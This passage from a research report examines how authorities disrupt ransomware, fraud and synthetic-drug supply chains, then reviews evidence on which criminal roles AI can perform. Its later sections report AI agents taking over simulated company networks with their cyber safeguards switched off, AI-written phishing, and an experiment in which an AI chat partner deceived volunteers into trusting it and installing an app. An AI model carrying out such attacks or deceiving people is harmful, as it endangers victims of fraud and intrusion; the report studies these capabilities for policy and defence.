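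Accounts also closed for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after each account fell out of use by looking at their own next purchase from the same seller.

| Next purchase from the seller | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
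| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but did not make pharmacies more likely to stop taking payments altogether. Software sellers did stop more often, though that comparison is based on 16 accounts. Some sellers also learned to recognise and refuse test purchases, so a failed order did not always mean that a seller had no bank.

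Changing banks still cost the sellers money. Banks commonly hold back about 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, in case customers demand refunds. A seller that loses its account is likely to forfeit this money, which can exceed $1 million in many cases, and cannot take card payments until it finds another bank.

*Priceless*, by McCoy and colleagues, gives further evidence that the software campaign worked. One manufacturer went after every seller and pursued each new account they opened, so banks had little reason to accept them as customers. Several sellers told their advertisers that they were closing, and one forum user wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software). The pharmacies faced less thorough pressure and had more money to resist it. The paper therefore supports persistent campaigns against a whole sector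 much more than scattered account closures.

The remaining pharmacies adapted in ways that made selling harder or riskier. Several began checking new customers by phone or asking for identity documents, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were now completed. Close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments were correctly labeled by type of business at the start of the study, but by the end almost 70 percent were falsely labeled, which exposed the sellers and their banks to heavier penalties.

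Some sellers tried Bitcoin and PayPal instead of card payments, without success. Their customers wanted cheap pills or software and could easily shop elsewhere. But a scam victim who believes he is investing in cryptocurrency will buy it because the scammer tells him to, so the scammer doesn't need the card networks. The success described in *Priceless* is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if banks put the same pressure on scam compounds.

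Cutting off payments can work outside retail, however. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, measured an attempt to do this to booters. He concluded that it could limit the sellers' ability to operate and make it riskier for them to accept payments.

### Why were money mules the limiting step?

Stealing bank passwords has a bottleneck at the payment stage, similar to the one in selling pills. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, derived this from an American rule that limits a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50. Most banks go further and promise to refund everything.

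If a thief with a password could easily make untraceable, irreversible transfers, any dishonest customer could send her own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. This fraud would bankrupt banks. Since banks still offer refunds, Florêncio and Herley infer that they must be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password.

A thief needs somebody to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In one example, the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who often believes he has a legitimate job handling payments for a foreign firm. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends on $8,100 by a method the bank cannot reverse. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the mule owes the $8,100 that the thief now has.

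Mules were also scarce. One criminal network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed over 150 mules, reported that most received only one transfer. At one transfer per mule, that network alone would have needed roughly 300,000 mules a year to empty the accounts. A Cisco security report estimated that available mules could handle as few as one in 10,000 stolen credentials. Thieves offered stolen passwords for no more than about 5 percent of the money in the accounts, which makes sense only if getting the money out was the hard part.

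The evidence is from American consumer accounts more than a decade ago, and the Cisco figure is rough. Florêncio and Herley name the banks' own fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. Still, their argument explains why someone who steals millions of passwords may make very little money.

Banks can attack the mule step by checking the identity of people who open accounts, freezing accounts that receive stolen money and reversing transfers. Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts reported by Krebs, four from companies and one from a charity, in which criminals took a total of about $5 million. Banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. Krebs chose which cases to write about, so they do not establish how much banks usually recover, but they do show that a bank has to act quickly, before the mule sends the money on.

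Unlike action against the three banks behind the spam, arresting one mule may stop only one transfer. But when a bank gets better at spotting mule accounts, every thief who uses that bank has to work harder. This defence is weaker against investment scams, because victims make the transfers themselves and may not report them for weeks. Rules on reimbursement and freezing funds matter more in those cases.

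### The marketplaces that serve scam operators

Scam operators can buy mule accounts, along with most other things in the script, from guarantee marketplaces. These are networks of Chinese-language chat groups, mostly on Telegram, in which thousands of merchants sell personal data, technology and money laundering. The marketplace holds a deposit from each merchant, which it can use to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether pegs to the dollar. Because the deposits make it safer to deal with strangers, an enormous amount of trade has concentrated in a few marketplaces.

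RUSI calls Huione Guarantee, which opened in 2021, the largest illicit online marketplace ever. It handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, the best-known of the early online drug markets. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose payment company, Huione Pay, processed at least $103 billion.

In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime agency began designating Huione Group as a money laundering concern, a step towards cutting it off from American banks. Telegram then banned thousands of channels belonging to the group's marketplace, and Huione announced that it was closing. The marketplace's incoming payments fell to almost nothing, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. But its merchants moved at once to Tudou Guarantee, a competitor in which Huione owned 30 percent. Within six weeks,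 Tudou was taking in as much as Huione had before the ban.

Telegram's ban closed Huione's marketplace but not its payment service, Huione Pay. Huione Pay's volume rose by 50 percent after the ban and then settled about 10 percent above its earlier level, according to *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. TRM Labs thinks this was probably because Tudou's merchants used Huione Pay to hold their money.

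Telegram banned another marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, at the same time. Xinbi rebuilt its channels on Telegram, and its daily income nearly doubled between May and December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Telegram did not ban it again that year. The company said it had decided to stop banning guarantee marketplaces because they helped Chinese users escape controls on moving money abroad.

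Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, who were pursuing Prince Group, the alleged front for a large scam and trafficking operation. Three marketplaces each announced that they had acquired Tudou's business, but much of its volume went to Xinbi, according to Flare's *The Tudou Succession*. In April, China had the chairman of Huione Group extradited. Huione's customers had already had a year to go elsewhere by June, when the US Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that Huione's subsidiaries had used, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026).

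Some of these moves failed. When Huione tried to move its users to another messaging app, ChatMe, few followed, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. Merchants moved easily to a marketplace that already had customers on Telegram, but not to an app without existing customers. This fits RUSI's argument that governments should pressure Telegram and Tether, on which all the marketplaces depend, instead of chasing one marketplace after another. Tether would have roughly the role of the card networks in *Priceless*. It would have to keep identifying and freezing the marketplaces' wallets, since new ones cost almost nothing to create.

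On 9 September 2026, authorities acted against several services and assets Xinbi relied on. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, which it said had processed over $24 billion, and the developers of its messaging app and digital wallet (*Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, 2026). The Justice Department seized infrastructure and wallets, and prosecutors froze $52 million in cryptocurrency across the network (Fox Business, *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans*, 2026). Telegram banned Xinbi again the same day.

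This attack was broader than the one on Huione, but Xinbi had prepared for it. It had been steering merchants towards the messaging app SafeW and the wallet since June 2025, and the move sped up when Tudou closed. The second Telegram ban came 15 months after Xinbi started building an alternative to Telegram.

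## Which handoffs do authorities attack in the drug trade?

Synthetic drug producers need chemicals, equipment, a building and a way to get the product to buyers. Most depend on other people for all of these, and the authorities have attacked each handoff. Their largest measured success came from cutting off precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug, but the drug market they disrupted had largely recovered within 18 months. Arrests have usually had less effect, because the people who remain replace those arrested.

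### The script of a synthetic drug

The *National Strategic Assessment of Drug-Related Serious and Organised Crime in the Netherlands* (2022), by the Dutch National Police, divides the synthetic drug trade into seven stages: precursors, other chemicals, equipment, premises, manufacture, waste and sales. For 2019 and 2020, the police linked 2,322 people to at least one role in these stages.

Dutch producers get most of their precursors from China, and couriers drive other chemicals into the country by van. The equipment comes from people in the metal and glass trades, some of whom build it on their company's premises. Estate agents and other brokers find buildings, often with a front man to sign the lease. The landlord almost always knows what his tenants are doing, and charges €5,000 to €15,000 a week. Technicians then make the drug, other workers press it into tablets, and someone gets rid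 of the chemical waste.

Transport adds much of the value. A kilo of methamphetamine that cost €7,000 to €8,000 at a Dutch laboratory sold for €100,000 to €120,000 in Australia. Wholesalers hide drugs in freight, hire couriers or use the post, while retailers sell on the street or online. *Crime script analysis of drug importation into Australia* (2023) uses 18 court sentencing transcripts to break the online route into preparation, access, purchase, receipt and storage. It shows that an online buyer need not meet the seller, but somebody still has to take delivery.

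Money changes hands throughout the script. Dutch producers pay landlords, technicians and equipment makers in cash. Suppliers in China and Poland want payment before shipping, so producers use financial specialists to move money abroad, and many also use cryptocurrency. Some of the profits go into foreign property.

Almost every stage of the drug trade needs goods, a place or someone to be physically present. The exceptions are tasks such as finding customers, setting up companies, arranging payments and advising technicians, which a seller might one day hand to AI.

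*Crime Script Analysis of Drug Manufacturing In Clandestine Laboratories* (2011), based on 25 court cases, also divides manufacture into seven stages. It concludes that measures aimed at locations, chemicals and equipment might do the most damage. Court cases cover only laboratories that police found, and the Dutch figures have a similar bias. Police often catch people in the act of making or selling drugs, which helps explain why they linked 1,072 people to sales and only 103 to equipment.

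Police can also find a producer through the premises, without an informant. Dutch police found 167 drug laboratories in 2024, 98 of them in homes, and 217 places where producers had dumped chemical waste, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). An explosion at a Rotterdam laboratory killed three people that February. A producer working alone would still have waste to dump and could still have accidents.

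### Cutting off precursors

Seizing finished drugs rarely does traffickers lasting harm. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers treat a lost shipment as a cost of business and "can usually just replace it." Precursor chemicals look like a better target because many producers may depend on a few chemical companies, which trade legally, keep records and can lose their licences.

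Chemicals used to make drugs also have ordinary uses, so regulators cannot simply restrict supply and have to identify suspicious buyers. Less than 0.1 percent of the legal output of the main chemical used to process heroin ends up in heroin production. Dutch wholesalers must report suspicious orders, and the National Police of the Netherlands say that attempts to buy this chemical from wholesalers often fail as a result. Some smugglers still obtain it through front companies.

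American authorities tried cutting off suppliers in 1995. Methamphetamine producers were getting their precursor from a handful of companies that sold it as tablets, some by mail order. Between May and December, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 25 metric tons of it from three companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Legitimate chemical firms also helped stop 11 more shipments, totalling 15.5 tons, from reaching such companies.

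In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used this sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment. They tracked methamphetamine's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug use among people arrested, and crime to see what changed when the precursor became scarce and how long the change lasted.

| Measure | Change after the 1995 action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
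| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Methamphetamine use among arrestees | Fell 55 percent | Not given separately |
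| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | Not applicable |

The evidence is strong because several independent measures changed together after a known event. A shift in police work could explain fewer arrests, but not a weaker drug or fewer hospital admissions. Price alone would have suggested that the disruption ended within four months, but its effects on health lasted much longer.

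Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the success came from "a highly concentrated input supply market" and may be hard to repeat for drugs such as cocaine and heroin. Because there were so few suppliers, acting against them had a large effect, but the market could recover once producers found new ones. The action had no clear effect on property and violent crime, so a smaller drug market should not be assumed to mean less crime of other kinds.

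American states later restricted sales of over-the-counter medicines that people used to make methamphetamine. Because the restrictions began at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states that had them with states that did not yet, in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). They estimate that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent.

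That did not necessarily make methamphetamine scarce. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule requiring a prescription for the same medicines. They found no evidence that it changed the price of methamphetamine. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, because production may move to other states.

These laws matter for lone operators. Somebody who cooks a small batch at home from pharmacy medicines may have no criminal supplier to inform on him, but he still has to get past the pharmacist. The lack of a criminal handoff made little difference to the authorities because they could control a legal one. But the large producers who supplied the market did not depend on pharmacies.

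Producers can also change the chemical they use. After the authorities put one precursor on the international control list, the Dutch police began finding a substitute more often. Regulators listed that one too in 2020, and police soon saw signs of a third. According to FIOD's *Precursors and other raw materials for drugs* (2025), a page by the Dutch financial investigation service, many of these substitutes have no legal use and exist only to get round the law. Criminologists call this displacement: crime moves to another method, supplier, target or place after an intervention. Finding the next substitute takes expertise, which is one reason to ask whether AI could speed it up.

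### Did fentanyl run short?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, kills more Americans by overdose than any other drug. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, fell by about a third, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. Overdose deaths from all drugs totaled almost 108,000 in 2022. They continued to fall in 2025, to a provisional total of 68,632, according to Liu's (2026) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee.

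In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that a large part of the explanation is that fentanyl became harder to get. Without production figures from traffickers, they relied on indirect evidence from American and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions.

On a Reddit forum about fentanyl, the word "drought" appeared 10 to 15 times as often in 2023 as before, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment reported that purity declined through 2024 and that there were signs Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain some precursor chemicals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. American officials seized more than 50,000 pounds of fentanyl in 2024, the first year since at least 2019 in which the total did not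 rise.

The comparison with Canada is the most useful part of the argument. Canada and the United States have very different drug policies, yet Vangelov's university, the University of Maryland, reports strongly parallel trends in the two countries. That makes it harder to credit an American treatment programme or border measure for the fall in fentanyl overdose deaths. PsyPost's *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (2026) explains that events in Mexico are also a less likely cause, because Mexican cartels supply the American market while much of Canada's fentanyl is made in Canada. Both countries' producers have relied on precursors from China, so restrictions there could affect both.

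Peter Reuter, another of the researchers, argues that lower demand for fentanyl does not explain the drop, because it should have reduced the price, and the price did not fall. He also thinks the drop is too large to be explained by naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

Others give more weight to changes among users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the research excellent but doubts that any single cause is enough. It points to naloxone, safer ways of taking drugs and greater caution among users who know how dangerous the supply has become. Many of the people at greatest risk may also have already died. That could happen in Canada and the United States at about the same time, so the parallel trends do not rule it out.

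Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl is not the same as less fentanyl, and criticises the reliance on Reddit posts. Weaker doses should kill fewer people whatever made them weaker, so the fall in purity could explain much of the fall in deaths. But it would not show that producers had run out of precursors, because dealers might have diluted the drug for other reasons.

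China's role is the least certain. Deaths began falling in mid-2023, but the American and Chinese presidents did not agree to resume cooperation against drugs until that November. Liu warns against assuming that China reduced American fentanyl deaths. The methamphetamine study had an event with a known date and large seizures from named suppliers. The fentanyl researchers have to infer both the shortage and its cause, so their conclusion is plausible but considerably weaker.

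Vangelov argues that the disruption to precursor supplies has saved tens of thousands of lives, even if producers eventually find other sources.

### Removing people from a network

After arrests, the people who remain can reorganise. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot tested this for Dutch cannabis growing in *The relative ineffectiveness of criminal network disruption* (2014). Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises the study.

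They combined police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012, including informants' reports, with arrest records from the same region and period. They used these to map who dealt with whom across several criminal markets. They then removed everyone who had no part in cannabis growing and worked out each remaining person's role, from cultivation to sale. Some roles were common and easy to fill. Others looked vulnerable, including coordinators, owners of shops that sold growing equipment, and specialists such as people who tampered with the electricity supply.

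The researchers then removed people from the map in a computer simulation, using five strategies. Two targeted people with the most influential positions in the network, two targeted people with the most valuable skills or roles, and the fifth removed people at random as a comparison. The simulated network could recover after each removal, and the researchers tried three rules for how its members would find new partners.

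None of the strategies worked well, and in some cases the network became more efficient than before. The original network had developed under little pressure and was somewhat inefficient. Losing a partner gave members a reason to reorganise, and their new connections were sometimes better. Recently formed networks were easier to disrupt than established ones.

Duijn and colleagues argued that police can still act against a network that has become more efficient, because it has also become more visible and so less secure. Its members come out of hiding to deal with new people, and police who keep watching can identify the replacements and strike again.

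*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), a newer Dutch study available as a preprint, is less encouraging. It used police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to build a model in which each person decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with, weighing the gains against the risks. The study simulated arrests, the recruitment of informants, and programmes that reconnect offenders with society.

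Arrests worked best when they removed people who linked others together, but many simulated networks later returned to their earlier level of crime, and some ended above it. The survivors could also have fewer connections, making them harder for police to detect. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes networks breaking into smaller, more specialised groups, and reports that the researchers favour continuous monitoring over single large operations.

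The two studies disagree about whether police see more or less after a crackdown. The answer depends on how people replace lost partners, because contacting strangers exposes them, while relying only on a few trusted associates makes them harder to find. Each model makes assumptions about this behaviour. Berlusconi (2021) notes that few empirical studies examine how criminal networks recover, and even fewer cover drug trafficking.

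A 2020 police operation provides some evidence from outside the simulations. European police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and arrested more than 800 people. Within months the Dutch authorities were again reporting very large drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon recovered, according to van Elteren and colleagues. The Rotterdam figures are weak evidence of recovery, because seizures can also rise when police get better at finding drugs, but they suggest that the trade had not collapsed.

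### Connections and skills

Brokers and specialists matter for different reasons, so removing them causes different problems. A broker connects people who would not otherwise deal with each other, while a specialist can do something that few others can, even if he knows hardly anyone. Network researchers measure a person's importance as a broker by betweenness, which is how often he lies on the shortest path between two others.

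*Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compares these approaches in another simulation. Removing people with high betweenness broke up the network in the fewest steps, ahead of removing those who held the money or the precursor chemicals. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, which uses data on a street gang, likewise finds that removing the most central and highest-ranking members has the largest immediate effect, but the simulated gang became more compact as it recovered.

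When a broker disappears, the buyers, technicians and suppliers he introduced still have their skills and goods, and need only another introduction. The National Police of the Netherlands say that people in the Dutch drug trade know each other through multiple contacts, which should make a new introduction easier. When a scarce specialist disappears, introductions help only if somebody else has the same skill. Otherwise producers have to train a replacement or bring one in from abroad.

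Dutch police figures show that some drug production specialists are much scarcer than others. In 2019 and 2020 the police identified 328 laboratory technicians but only 17 equipment makers and six chief cooks, who train the technicians and solve problems during production. Equipment makers and chief cooks tend to work for several networks at once, so arresting one could affect many producers. The police suggest that action against these two groups could seriously hamper production.

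Nobody has tested this, and the numbers may be small partly because such people hide well. The same police analysis estimates that the wider network can lose up to five connected people without interruption. Police might therefore have to catch nearly all the chief cooks in a short time to have much effect.

Producers can also import expertise. Forbidden Stories' *Breaking Bad in Europe*, an investigation by a consortium of journalists, describes Mexican methamphetamine cooks whom Mexican brokers recruited to work for Dutch gangs. Police who want to keep a skill scarce may need to arrest the brokers as well as the specialists, because brokers can find replacements.

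AI could change this calculation for skills that consist mainly of knowledge. A chief cook's advice is at least partly information, while an equipment maker delivers a heavy object that somebody has to build and transport.

### Information and physical goods in the three trades

Ransomware, fraud and the drug trade all leave offenders with money they need to spend safely. They differ in how much of the earlier work can be done on a computer, and so in how much crime control depends on physical goods or on companies that check customers.

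| | Ransomware | Fraud | Synthetic drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that is mainly information | Writing software, breaking into networks, negotiating | Finding victims, inventing identities, writing messages | Finding customers, arranging payments, technical advice |
| What offenders still have to obtain | Servers, and a way to collect and cash out the ransom | Phone numbers, online accounts, and bank accounts or wallets | Chemicals, equipment, premises, transport and a cash-out |
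| Who can refuse or report them | Hosting firms, ransom negotiators, cryptocurrency exchanges | Phone companies, platforms, banks, card networks | Chemical suppliers, pharmacists, carriers, landlords, banks |

Ransomware control relies most on information work, and police would lose much of their evidence if AI replaced the developer, access broker and negotiator.

Fraud is an intermediate case because software can do the patient talking needed to persuade a victim, but the scammer still needs a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet to receive the money. As scammers move from bank transfers to cryptocurrency, exchanges and the issuers of digital currencies gain more control over these payments.

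Authorities control synthetic drugs mostly by restricting physical goods. The effects can be temporary, as the recovery of the methamphetamine market showed, but much of this control works whether or not the producer has partners. A drug producer who replaced all his accomplices with software would still need somebody to sell him chemicals, a building to work in and a way to move the product, whereas a ransomware attacker who did the same would have only the payment left to arrange.

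## Which criminal roles can AI perform?

In tests, AI can already do most of the computer work in a ransomware attack and most of the writing in a scam. The evidence that AI can do the job is strongest for taking over a company's network and for winning a stranger's trust. It is weak for negotiating ransoms and weaker still for making drugs.

### Taking over a network

After someone gets into a company's network, an affiliate has to turn that access into control of the whole system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In AISI's tests, they must attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help.

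In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In a later round of tests, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

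AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route to a takeover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Volkov, the broker who worked with Yanluowang, charged up to $1,000 for access to a network that somebody else still had to take over.

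The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Cost is unlikely to hold offenders back. According to AISI figures in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. The cheaper model is also less capable, so its runs are less likely to succeed.

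Any assessment of this role may soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

An access broker's job is different because he has to get in from outside. The closest test of this is FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular, the security company that ran the test, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. But it failed most of the medium and hard tasks and solved none in the top category.

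FrontierCyber probably overstates how hard the broker's job is. The NCSC and NCA noted in their 2023 paper that criminals do not need to discover new flaws, because so many devices lack the updates that fix old ones. Brokers can also trick an employee into letting them in.

### Deceiving people

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a link or give up a password. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Heiding and colleagues set out to automate the whole job, from researching each target in public sources to sending the message. In the experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked the link, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In a 2022 forecast, AI matched experts only under optimistic assumptions, and the experts' click rate was estimated at just 30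 percent.

More recent experiments suggest that AI-written messages are convincing, though they measured people's opinions rather than real clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated real phishing emails and another rated emails that AI had written using the target's social media posts. The second group rated its emails as more realistic, averaging 4.17 compared with 3.77, and as not very suspicious.

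*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested how much it helps to tailor a message to its target, using 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages at four levels of personalisation. People chose to open the link in 36.9 percent of cases. They rated the most personal messages 7.6 points more convincing, on a 100-point scale, than the least personal ones. A human writer might not think this modest gain worth hours of research, but with AI the research takes almost no effort, so an offender can personalise every message.

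A scam that lasts weeks is a harder test of AI than a single email. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. The other 13 percent ran the operation, laundered the money, looked after the technology and persuaded targets to invest.

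The researchers then tested whether AI could do the work of the 87 percent. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat by text with two partners for seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typing mistakes, paused before replying and went offline at night. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

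Twenty-two people finished the study. They reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human one and sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages. About 46 percent installed the app that the AI recommended, while 18 percent installed the one that the human recommended. One volunteer asked whether her new friend was using AI and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects.

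The difference in installations was about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were beginners, whereas workers in compounds have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, unlike real targets. On the other hand, the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that AI can build trust at least as well as a newly trained person, but poor evidence of how much better it is.

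The study also did not test the last stage, when the victim hands over money. People who had worked in the compounds consistently said that senior specialists take over then, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to remain a human job even as AI takes over more of the earlier work.

### Coding, translation, negotiation and stolen data

AI is good at writing software, but criminals could already buy software cheaply. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. AI may matter more for adapting and repairing such software, which used to require a developer or the seller's help.

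Translation is the role AI has most clearly taken over, so a scam operator no longer has to recruit people who speak the victim's language. From late 2024, researchers asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history.

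Ransom negotiation, like the scam experiment, depends on persuading someone by text. But a company under attack knows it is dealing with a criminal and often has a professional negotiator. It is easier to judge whether AI can sort stolen data. The task is to read many files and pick out those that would embarrass the victim or show how much it could pay, which is ordinary document work for a language model.

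### Selling drugs and making them

An online drug seller has to advertise, answer buyers' questions and handle complaints. AI that can hold a stranger's interest for a week could probably do these tasks, and buyers are easier to deal with than scam victims because they already want the product. The evidence is indirect because it comes from volunteers chatting about their lives, not from drug customers.

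AI cannot mix chemicals or carry equipment, so the only part of drug manufacture it might take over is the advice that a chief cook gives to technicians. The advice would have to be good and also usable by someone with little experience, who may not notice a problem or be able to describe it.

AI could also help to design precursors that are not yet on any control list. If it suggested substitutes quickly, the lists might always be out of date. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, and its work covers chemistry. General skill in chemistry makes this concern plausible, but does not show that AI has designed a precursor that a factory could make and a producer could use. Producers were already switching to substitutes before such systems existed, so AI might speed up the search but is not necessary for it.

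### The roles compared

In this table, "alone" means that AI did the main work of the role without human help, either in a test or in routine use. "Probably" means the verdict rests on indirect evidence.

| Trade | Role | Best evidence | Newest test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Access broker | Found new flaws in real software but failed most harder tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | With a skilled user |
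| Ransomware | Affiliate | Took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Alone |
| Ransomware | Developer | Indirect: skill at ordinary software work | – | Probably with a skilled user |
| Ransomware | Negotiator | Indirect: persuasion in scam-style chats | – | Not shown |
| Ransomware | Sorter of stolen data | Indirect: ordinary document work | – | Probably alone |
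| Fraud | Phishing writer | 54 percent clicked, the same as for human experts | Ratings from September 2026 | Alone |
| Fraud | Worker who wins victims' trust | 46 percent did as the AI asked, 18 percent as the human asked | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Alone |
| Fraud | Translator | Daily use in scam compounds | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Alone |
| Fraud | Specialist who gets the money | Insiders say that senior people still do it | – | Not done |
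| Drugs | Advertiser and customer service | Indirect: scam-style chats | – | Probably alone |
| Drugs | Precursor designer | Indirect: general skill in chemistry | – | Not shown |
| Drugs | Technician | The work is physical | – | Not done |

Mules, launderers and couriers are missing because their jobs require a bank account or a body.

### How much does AI help a ten-person group?

Knowing whether AI can perform each role does not tell us how likely a whole attack is to succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to calculate that likelihood for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). Their most detailed example is a ransomware affiliate of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. It rents its ransomware from a larger group and attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees.

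The model calculates yearly harm by multiplying the number of such groups, the number of attacks each attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Without AI, the estimates are 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $800,000 in damage per success, which comes to $102 million a year.

Labour is a major limit on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues assume that half of attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of a little over four days. With six members attacking and four looking after tools and servers, the group could make about 150 attempts a year, allowing for time lost to coordination. Other evidence suggested 350 or 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

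To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps. Every step has to work, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given that the step before it succeeded:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Researching targets and obtaining tools are assumed to succeed, because the victim cannot prevent them. Experts then estimated how much AI would raise the chance of success at each remaining step, except those that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

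| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious software | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Learn the layout of the network | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Stay in contact with the machines | 90% | Not re-estimated |
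| Copy the data out | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% |
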